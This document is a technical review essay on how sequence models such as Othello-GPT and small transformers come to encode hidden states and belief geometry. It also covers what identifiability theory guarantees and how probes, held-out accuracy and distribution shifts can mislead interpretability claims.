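# How sequence models recover hidden structure, and when it fails on unfamiliar inputs

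## Hidden structure, partial observations and unfamiliar inputs

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict symbols in a sequence, such as the next word of a sentence or a missing amino acid in a protein. Its training data contains only the symbols, not a description of what produced them. Yet researchers have found that the numbers inside these networks often encode facts about the source of the symbols. They study how this happens and whether it still holds when the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

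The standard example is the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares in the order they were filled. The lists don't show the discs' colours, which discs flipped, or that C4 is next to C5. Yet a small second model, trained to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from Othello-GPT's internal numbers, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same procedure was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network.

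### What the network computes, and what it trains on

The symbols that a network works with are its tokens. In a language model they are words or pieces of words. Othello-GPT has 60 of them, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). The network first swaps each token for a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer is one step of the computation. In the plainest kind of network, as Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out, layer $j$ turns its input $x_{j-1}$ into

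$$x_j = \sigma_j(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

where training adjusts the numbers in $W_j$ and $b_j$ (the parameters), and $\sigma_j$ is a fixed function that bends the result, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The vector that a layer puts out for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The individual numbers are activations. Othello-GPT has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so its representation of a game after twenty moves, at layer 5, is one particular list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from such lists while the network itself stays frozen.

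Most current sequence models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. A head moves information from one position in the sequence to another. At each position $i$ it computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and it then gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. What the head passes on at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing". A head at "cabinet", where the network has to predict "are" and not "is", might put most of its weight on "keys". Othello-GPT has eight heads in each layer.

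Training of this kind needs no human labels. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call it self-supervised, because the data themselves provide the right answers. Two versions matter here. In masked prediction, the training program hides some tokens and the network fills them in from both sides: given "The nurse ___ the patient's pulse", it should put high probability on "took" or "checked". Many protein models train this way, with amino acids in place of words. In next-symbol prediction the network has only the earlier tokens, so after "The nurse took the patient's" it must spread its bets over "pulse", "temperature", "hand" and so on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the second version as a series of classification problems over the vocabulary, one for each position. The network assigns a whole sequence the probability

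$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the sequences in the data probable, which amounts to making $-\sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ small. Neither objective has a term for the board, or for the shape of the protein. Any internal arrangement that predicts equally well scores equally well.

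### What stays hidden

Latent structure means facts about the source of the data that determine or constrain the symbols without appearing among them. The board position in Othello is latent structure because it determines which moves are legal. A protein's folded shape is also latent structure because it limits which amino acids can evolve at positions that touch.

A network in this situation observes its source only partially. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) describes a simulator that holds a state $s_t$ and renders it into an observation $o_t$. In Othello, the state is the full board and the observation is a single move. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears the players call their moves but cannot see the board, and after many games begins to call out legal moves itself.

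How much the observations reveal about the hidden state varies from problem to problem. One Othello move reveals little, but the full list of moves determines the position exactly, and a simple program can compute it by replaying the game. In other problems, the observations never fully determine the hidden state. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trains networks to estimate an average effect from several studies, given each study's estimate and its sampling variance. The correct weight for each study also depends on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the network isn't told and can infer only roughly from a handful of noisy estimates. Even a perfect reasoner would be left with a range of plausible values for this variation, which limits how accurately any probe could recover it.

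### Present, used, persistent

Papers in this field move too easily from "a probe can decode the board" to "the network tracks the board" to "the network understands Othello", although each claim needs different evidence.

A probe tests whether the structure is present in the representation at all. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a story from child psychology, in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out. A model that correctly answers that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard may only have seen the story before or picked up on a surface cue. If a probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, then the activations encode the distinction between his belief and reality. Even this inference needs some care, because a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the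 task itself. For example, the list of Othello moves contains all the information needed to work out the board, so a probe that could do that computation could recover the board from the moves alone.

A model can encode hidden structure in its activations without using it to produce its output. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that probes are built to detect whether and how a network encodes something. They don't show what the network does with that information. The usual test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations so that the probe's output indicates a different state, then checks whether the model's predictions change to match. In Maxi's case, the researcher would shift the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the model now predicts that he will go to the green cupboard.

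Whether the structure persists on unfamiliar inputs matters for the other two questions as well, because every probe score and every intervention comes from a particular set of inputs, usually one much like the training data. When a probe's score drops on new inputs, the cause is hard to identify. The network may have stopped encoding the structure, or it may still encode it in a form that the old probe can't detect. Garg adds that the new inputs may carry less information about the hidden quantity, in which case no representation could have prevented the drop.

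The phrase "world model" is ambiguous in the same way. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use it to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the latent state, a sense now common in interpretability research. A good probe result is enough to meet this definition. Under a stricter definition, the network must represent the rules as well as the state, and use them to make its predictions. The stricter definition is the better one to keep, because the term is interesting mostly for what it suggests about behaviour.

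### The training distribution and its support

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training distribution $P$, which assigns each possible input the probability that the process behind the training data produces it. The support of $P$ is the set of inputs with probability above zero, and it is much larger than the training set. For example, twenty million games are a tiny sample of legal Othello games, so a new random game is almost certainly new to the network, but it is still in the support. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are those that the process would produce rarely or never, so they include low-probability inputs in the support as well as everything outside it.

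Much of the literature focuses on covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct output for any given input stays the same. *Contextures* (2025) distinguishes shifts that introduce inputs from outside the training support from shifts that only concentrate on part of it. We can tell which has happened in a board game with known rules, but nobody can list the support for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so in that case the distinction is more of a guide than a test.

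Asking in what way an input is unfamiliar seems more useful than the older distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, which depends on how interpolation is defined. Freeborn describes two definitions. One is staying inside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest region without dents that contains them all), which makes nearly every prediction on high-dimensional data extrapolation. The other is staying close to the lower-dimensional surface along which natural data tend to lie, and most of the same predictions then count as interpolation.

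### Four ways to be unfamiliar

An input can come from a rare or missing region of the data. Othello has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. Li and colleagues built a second training set without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, and tested on games that this set could not have contained. They note that the positions in those games need not all be new, since different orders of play can lead to the same board. Inputs missing from the training data can therefore still correspond to latent states that appear in it.

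A new combination of familiar parts is a different problem, because the training data cover each part well. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses training pictures of waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, then adds waterbirds on land in the test. If $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$ are the sets of values that each attribute takes in training, the new input's pair of values lies in $\mathcal{Z}_1 \times \mathcal{Z}_2$ but did not occur in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) reserves the word "compositional" for this situation, which excludes kinds of birds that never appeared in training.

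Let $u = 1$ for a waterbird and $0$ for a landbird, and let $v = 1$ for a land background and $0$ for water. People would want the rule $g(u,v) = u$, which detects waterbirds on any background. The rule $h(u,v) = u(1-v)$ detects only waterbirds on water. Both rules give the same answer on all three training combinations, so the training data doesn't favour $g$ over $h$. On the missing combination, a waterbird on land, $g$ gives 1 and $h$ gives 0. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict how a physical scene will change. These predictors can agree everywhere on the training support and disagree on new pairings of states and actions.

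Consistent renaming changes symbols but preserves the relations between them. In the lambda calculus, $\lambda x.\,x+1$ and $\lambda y.\,y+1$ are the same function, and logicians call such expressions alpha-equivalent. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, state that a model $M$ should satisfy $M(f(x)) = f(M(x))$ for a renaming $f$, so that renaming the input only renames the output. Chawla and colleagues built a renamed version of Othello called Iago, which keeps the usual board and rules but scrambles the assignment of tokens to squares. They included Iago games in training, so the scrambled names were familiar to their networks, but they would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on the standard names.

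Renaming fits the definition of covariate shift only in some cases. The variable names in the lambda example were arbitrary, so changing them leaves the task the same. An Othello token, however, stands for a specific square. If the token that used to mean C4 now means G7, the same string of tokens calls for different predictions, and a network with no information about the new assignment has no way to get them right. Its failure would not be evidence against the structure it learned.

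The last kind is a sequence that someone has chosen to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity do this in chess. Their program plays white against the network and makes only legal moves, but one of its strategies selects each move to tempt the network into an illegal reply. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and $M(b \mid s)$ for the probability that the network gives to move $b$. The program then picks

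$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

which is the legal move after which the network's favourite illegal reply is most probable. A sequence like this can lie entirely within the training support. If the training data were random legal games, every legal game within the length limit had some chance of turning up. The sequence is unfamiliar because of how the program selected it, and since the selection depends on the network under attack, a game that breaks one network may be harmless to another.

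### Why held-out accuracy says little about any of these

The routine check on a trained network is its accuracy on held-out test data, examples from the same source that took no part in training. The check does have value. A network that had merely stored its training examples would fail it. But the accuracy is an average over the training distribution,

$$A = \sum_x P(x)\, c(x)$$

with $c(x) = 1$ when the prediction for $x$ is correct and $0$ otherwise. Suppose a region of inputs has total probability $\varepsilon$. Errors on that region can lower $A$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If the region turns up once in 10,000 examples, a network can get every case in it wrong and still reach 99.99%, and a test set of 1,000 examples will probably contain no such case. The bound does give some reassurance about regions that are only moderately rare: with 99.99% overall, the error rate within a region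 that makes up 1% of the data cannot exceed 1%.

Outside the support, $P(x)$ is zero, so good average performance gives no assurance there. The rules $g$ and $h$ both score 100% on any test set that lacks waterbirds on land, however large it is. Renamed inputs also have zero probability if the source always uses the old names. For deliberately chosen sequences, the problem is averaging itself. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid sequence that can continue. A single counterexample therefore shows that a model is unsound, and averaging over random games is a poor way to find one.

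Test data from the same source as the training data also preserve any shortcuts the training data contained. Freeborn's example is an image classifier that relies on texture or background because these happen to correlate with the right label. It does more than memorise, and it will do well on held-out pictures in which the same coincidence holds. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, extend the worry to game models. Nearly all of a model's moves can be legal, and the board can be decoded from it nearly perfectly, even though what it has learned is probably the statistics of the sequences in its training distribution. The point about decoding matters for probes because researchers also tend to score them on held-out data from the same source.

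*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on training dynamics (*Position* (2026)), proposes a better test: a controlled shift in the inputs that keeps the supposed mechanism intact but breaks the competing shortcuts. For the classifier, this could mean testing it on waterbirds on land. Someone has to think of the shortcut before designing the test, which is manageable for a game whose rules fit on a page but much harder for ordinary text.

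## Why prediction can produce hidden structure, and where the guarantee ends

Training rewards a network only for putting high probability on the next symbol. Considering what the best possible predictor would have to remember helps explain why hidden structure might still appear.

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins and reports only heads or tails. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 0.9. After each toss there is a 0.1 chance that the person swaps coins, and at the start either coin is equally likely to be in use. The latent structure here is which coin is in use. If the first toss lands heads, Bayes' rule gives

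$$P(\text{biased}\mid H)=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.5}=0.643$$

The person may then swap coins, which moves the probability to $0.643\times 0.9+0.357\times 0.1=0.614$. The chance that the next toss lands heads is therefore $0.614\times 0.9+0.386\times 0.5=0.746$.

The pair (0.614, 0.386) is the predictor's belief state, meaning the probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. Nothing else about the past tosses can improve the forecast, because they help predict future tosses only by indicating which coin is in use now. Cruder summaries, such as a count of heads, give worse forecasts. The count is the same for heads then tails as for tails then heads, but the probability of the biased coin is 0.293 after the first sequence and 0.383 after the second. The next toss therefore lands heads with probability 0.617 after the first and 0.653 after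 the second.

Whenever two histories imply different futures, treating them alike raises a predictor's average loss, though the increase can be very small. In one example, using the best single forecast for both histories adds about 0.0007 to the average loss, on top of roughly 0.66 that no predictor can avoid. A network whose training stops slightly short of the optimum may never learn a distinction that reduces the loss so little.

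### More than the next symbol

With these coins, a belief $b$ in the biased coin gives heads a probability of $0.5+0.4b$, so the forecast and the belief carry the same information. For many sources, the forecast for the next symbol carries less information than the belief. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 knows that the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, but not which. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability. However, the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has only a one in four chance of being 0 for the second. A predictor that kept only the 50:50 forecast could not tell these cases apart,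 so it could not predict that later symbol correctly.

An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish all pasts that imply different distributions over the entire future. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, because they carry forward only their internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and work out a distinction when it becomes useful, so Shai and colleagues offer the claim about transformers as a hypothesis. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites their work as showing that transformers "must" represent the whole future, which is more than their argument supports.

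### Belief states in trained networks

The coin source is a small hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that it emits $x$ and goes to state $j$, given that it was in state $i$. The belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, then changes on seeing $x$ to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

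where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the coins, a head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.43, 0.27), and dividing by the sum, 0.70, gives (0.614, 0.386) again.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues chose a three-state source called Mess3 because its possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer on its output and fitted a linear regression from the last layer's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its result) to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the regression's output. It became sharper during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression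 mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network represents more than its next forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3's beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that held only its next forecast would show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues' other source is more informative because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token forecast. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect fit) much better than distances between forecasts ($R^2=0.31$). This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, which also gives a regression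 more numbers to fit with.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using a source made of two interacting agents. Each agent is a small probabilistic machine that reacts to the other's output. The network stored its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of the residual stream. When they replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. They report that such edits did not work well for some other processes.

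Separate storage also saves space. Suppose two agents each have three hidden states, and the belief must also track which of three actions one of them took last. A joint belief then needs $3\times3\times3-1=26$ dimensions, while separate beliefs need $3+3\times3-2=10$. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had covered the simpler case of parts that don't interact. The saving matters because a full belief space for a realistic source would not fit in the residual stream, so a network has to compress it. In Othello, the belief state is just the board position, since the moves determine it, but giving every possible position its own dimension would take far more than the residual stream's 512 dimensions.

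Balcells and colleagues tested six open large language models instead of small purpose-built networks. They prompted the language models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They had newly designed 30 of these sources, so those 30 were probably not in the training data. Late in the sequences, linear probes decoded the beliefs from the activations with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of sources, the beliefs could be decoded more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities, which rules out the Mess3 explanation for those families. Writing a different belief into the activations moved the output towards the forecast that belief implies, but writing in a random belief did not.

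This evidence about unfamiliar inputs is encouraging but limited. The researchers selected sources that the models could already predict well. In most families, the probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences with only short-range structure. And the interventions may have worked through the part of the belief that determines the next prediction, so it is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

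Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one model write text while a program nudged its activations along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed, but only to a neighbour. A second model, trained from scratch on this text, encoded the belief about the active direction with $R^2=0.49$. A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the active direction, and only about 0.08 comes from learning which directions tend to follow it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found one candidate that both prediction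 and intervention supported.

### Why observations alone do not fix the latents

Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. Training a network to predict can therefore make it keep the distinctions that matter for the future without determining which hidden variables actually generated the data. Those variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to a known class of transformations.

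Take an example adapted from Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*. A camera sees a cup and a knife, whose positions $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Some function $g$ turns them into an image, $x=g(z_1,z_2)$. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a different function turns them into exactly the same images. But each new variable combines information about the cup and the knife. Both descriptions give every image the same probability, so we can't tell which is right from images alone, however many we have.

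The same problem arises with other continuous distributions if $g$ can be any smooth function. One can stretch each latent until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair as above and stretch back, while $g$ changes to compensate. The latents therefore can't be recovered from observations alone when $g$ is unrestricted. Zheng and colleagues review the main ways to rule out these alternatives, which include side information such as a label for each observation, restrictions on the form of $g$, and data from interventions that change one latent at a time. A probe avoids the problem because the researcher trains it with the latents' true values.

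### What equal predictions guarantee

A more modest question has a better answer: if two networks make the same predictions, do they have the same representations? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the context, a vector of length $M$, and $g(y)$ is an output vector for token $y$. Most language models have this form. The ratio of the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ no longer contains the sum, and its logarithm is $(g(a)-g(b))^\top f(x)$. If a second model $(f',g')$ makes the same predictions, then

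$$(g'(a)-g'(b))^\top f'(x)=(g(a)-g(b))^\top f(x)$$

Repeating this for $M$ pairs of tokens and putting the difference vectors into matrices $L'$ and $L$ gives $L'^\top f'(x)=L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x)=Af(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every $x$. A linear probe that works on one model then has an exact counterpart for the other.

The invertibility requirement, known as the diversity condition, can hold only if the model has at least $M+1$ tokens in its vocabulary, where $M$ is the length of its vectors. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about a thousand numbers. Othello-GPT has too few, with 60 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, and a protein model whose tokens are the 20 amino acids will usually have too few as well.

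*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the condition, along with the requirement that both models use vectors of the same length. If two models make the same predictions, the parts of their final representations that affect the output still match up to a linear map. The rest can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. In Othello-GPT, the part that affects the output has at most 59 of the 512 dimensions. The paper also shows that certain linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can detect that a text is in English, hold in either all or none of the models with the same predictions, provided that the property lies in the part that affects the output. If a probe relies on the rest of the representation, equal predictions give no reason to expect the same result in another model. All of this applies only to the last layer, whereas many probing results come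 from the middle of a network.

Real networks' predictions also never match exactly, and nearly matching predictions do not guarantee similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close on the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose representations are not related by any linear map. They lengthen the output vectors until each model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The divergence then hardly depends on how a model ranks the unlikely answers, although that ranking carries the information about the geometry of its representations. They found a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so representations may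 be more similar in practice than the theorem alone suggests.

### Recovering individual latents

Even if the learned variables were an exact linear function of the true latents, they would still mix the cup with the knife. Zheng and colleagues start from LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to predict the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. If the latents follow a bell curve and change over time in a particular simple way, LeJEPA recovers them up to a rotation. DSReg then looks for the right rotation by checking which parts of the observation each recovered variable affects.

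The footprint $S_i$ of latent $i$ is the set of observed variables it affects. If the cup affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife affects pixels 2 and 3, there are four dependencies in total. After the rotation above, both mixed variables affect all three pixels, making six dependencies. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each latent, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical ($S_i\neq S_j$ whenever $i\neq j$) and the separate effects never cancel exactly. One footprint may contain another, so the condition allows a lamp that brightens every pixel. Earlier conditions of this type excluded such cases.

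The theorem also predicts that recovery can fail when two latents affect the same observed variables. If the cup and the knife both affected only pixels 1 and 2, the count would be four before and after mixing, and nothing would favour the true pair. In synthetic tests of this case, DSReg lost the individual latents but still recovered the two-dimensional space they span. It succeeded when the sets of affected variables differed by just one variable. These results support the theory well, though every benchmark was simulated or rendered. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the networks in the rest of this report, which predict tokens and whose latents aren't guaranteed to follow a bell curve.

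### Nothing in the data reaches outside the support

Each of these results concerns inputs that the training distribution can produce. Roeder and colleagues derive their key equation only for combinations of context and tokens that have positive probability in the data. Marconato and colleagues' theorem assumes that two models make the same predictions on every possible sequence, but training cannot establish this for sequences that never occur in real text.

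Like the two waterbird rules in the previous section, predictors that agree on the training support $S$ have the same average loss on the training distribution, even with unlimited data, however much they differ outside $S$. For example, if every training sequence contains 100 tosses, a predictor that keeps updating its belief after toss 100 and one that always answers 0.5 from then on score the same on every measure computed from that distribution.

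Real networks don't choose their behaviour outside $S$ at random, because architecture and training favour some functions over others. But a guarantee has to state what that preference is. It needs a class $\mathcal H$ of candidate functions and a larger set $T$ of inputs such that, for all $f$ and $f'$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$f=f' \text{ on } S \;\Longrightarrow\; f=f' \text{ on } T$$

The true rule must also belong to $\mathcal H$, and training must end at a member of $\mathcal H$ that matches it on $S$. If every candidate is a pair of coins with constant chances of heads and of swapping, a candidate's predictions for the first 100 tosses determine its predictions for all later tosses. If $\mathcal H$ contains every function, matching the true rule on $S$ does not constrain predictions outside $S$. Data from $S$ can rule out a class if no member fits, but cannot show that the true rule still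 belongs to it outside $S$. For example, if the person stops swapping coins after toss 100, the chance of swapping is not constant, but this cannot be detected from the training sequences.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism behind the data, rather than an approximation fitted to the data. Their clearest case is a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The network's output is made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue forever. When they trained such a network on $x^2$ between −1 and 4, it was slightly wrong almost everywhere in that range. Outside the range, its error grows without limit because the curve bends away from the straight line. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that these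 networks can extrapolate a straight line, because they can compute one exactly.

"Only when" seems too strong as a claim about every kind of extrapolation. A possible counterexample is a coin predictor that repeats a slightly wrong version of the belief update. Its error can be measured in the log-odds of the biased coin, $\log\frac{b}{1-b}$. Each toss adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which leaves an existing error unchanged, and accounting for the possible swap then multiplies the error by at most 0.8. If every step adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$, the total never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-0.8)=5\epsilon$. A predictor fitted on 100 tosses could therefore stay nearly right for 10,000 without being exact at any step. Rocha and colleagues could reply that repeating the same update is the right structure. But then structural equivalence has to allow for approximate numbers, and the distinction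 between exact and fitted models is less sharp than they make it.

The criterion also doesn't remove the need for an assumption. In one of their examples, a model that recovers the exact rule behind a synthetic curve can answer 56.3% of the queries far from the training data, while groups of ordinary networks give wrong answers to those queries with high confidence. The model succeeds only if the class of rules it searches contains the right one. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that in every repair they know of, a person built in the required structure beforehand.

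Their rule for mixed systems is more useful in practice. Under this rule, an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. For example, adding an exact legality checker to a chess network guarantees legal moves only if every move has to pass through the checker. Even then, the network still chooses among the legal moves, and its choices are as unreliable on strange positions as they were without the checker.

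## What a probe measures, and how to test one under a shift

Most of the evidence for hidden structure in trained networks comes from probes. A probe's score depends on the probe and the test inputs as well as on the network, so a high or low score alone does not show whether the network represents the structure.

To test whether a language model encodes the part of speech of each word, a researcher freezes the model and runs it on sentences that linguists have labelled. The researcher saves each word's vector from one layer, then trains a small classifier to predict the word's label from that vector alone. The researcher then scores the classifier on sentences it never saw in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, an early language model, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags such as singular noun or adjective.

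The simplest classifier is a linear probe,

$$p(y\mid h)=\operatorname{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

where $h$ is the saved vector. The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each tag, so $Ah+b$ gives each tag a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so this probe has about 46,000 weights. It can add up evidence from across the vector, but it can't detect, for example, that exactly one of two features is present.

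If the property is a number, such as the height of an object, the probe is a linear regression, $\hat y=w^\top h+b$. The usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average $\bar y$. It has no lower limit.

Researchers usually keep probes small so that the probes do not "dig" for information, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) puts it. However, a linear probe can miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.

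### Reading a whole tree

Unlike a part of speech, which belongs to one word, syntax links words to each other in a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole tree at once. Much later work on syntax in language models starts from their structural probe. An accompanying essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The verb "was" attaches directly to its subject, "chef". "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, because the path between them runs through "to", "went" and "chef".

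The probe learns a matrix $B$ and predicts the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ as the squared distance between their vectors after $B$ has transformed them:

$$\hat d_{ij}=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training chooses $B$ to bring these predictions close to the true distances $d_{ij}$ in sentences that people have parsed:

$$\min_B\sum_s\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\,d_{ij}-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

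where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. To get a tree back, the researcher connects all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of the true links that this tree contains.

Squaring the distance allows vectors to represent any tree exactly. If each link has a length of one and its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then going from "was" to "store" takes four perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras the squared straight-line distance between the two words is four. Unsquared distances fail when, for example, three words all attach to a fourth. Each of the three must be one unit from the fourth and two units from the other two, and no arrangement of points in ordinary space satisfies that.

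Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for ELMo and for BERT, a transformer trained by masked prediction, but not for their baselines. Neither ELMo nor BERT had seen a parse tree during training. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up in which one matrix recovered tree distances from a multilingual version of BERT in every language tested. It also describes a comparison in which BERT and ELMo scored better in most languages with one scheme for drawing the trees than with another, so the score depends partly on the linguists' conventions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the distances were designed to show which words are linked, but not the type and direction of each link.

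In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together, a weakness that average scores had hidden. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were just three words apart. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to attach "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The probes still found far more correct links overall than simple baselines did. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned the bias from their training data, in which most links join neighbouring words, or that the language models may encode long links poorly. A probe score alone can't show which explanation is right.

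### High scores for the wrong reason

A probe can easily learn part-of-speech tagging on its own. Many English words nearly always take the same tag, so the probe can do well by recognising each word from its vector and memorising its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for an adjective, every "cat" counted as an adjective. Knowledge of English can't help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise the words and memorise the list. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

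$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right. Adding a layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but raised accuracy on the random ones by 21.6 points, to 92.8%. Cutting the added layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real tags but lowered accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

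Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more.

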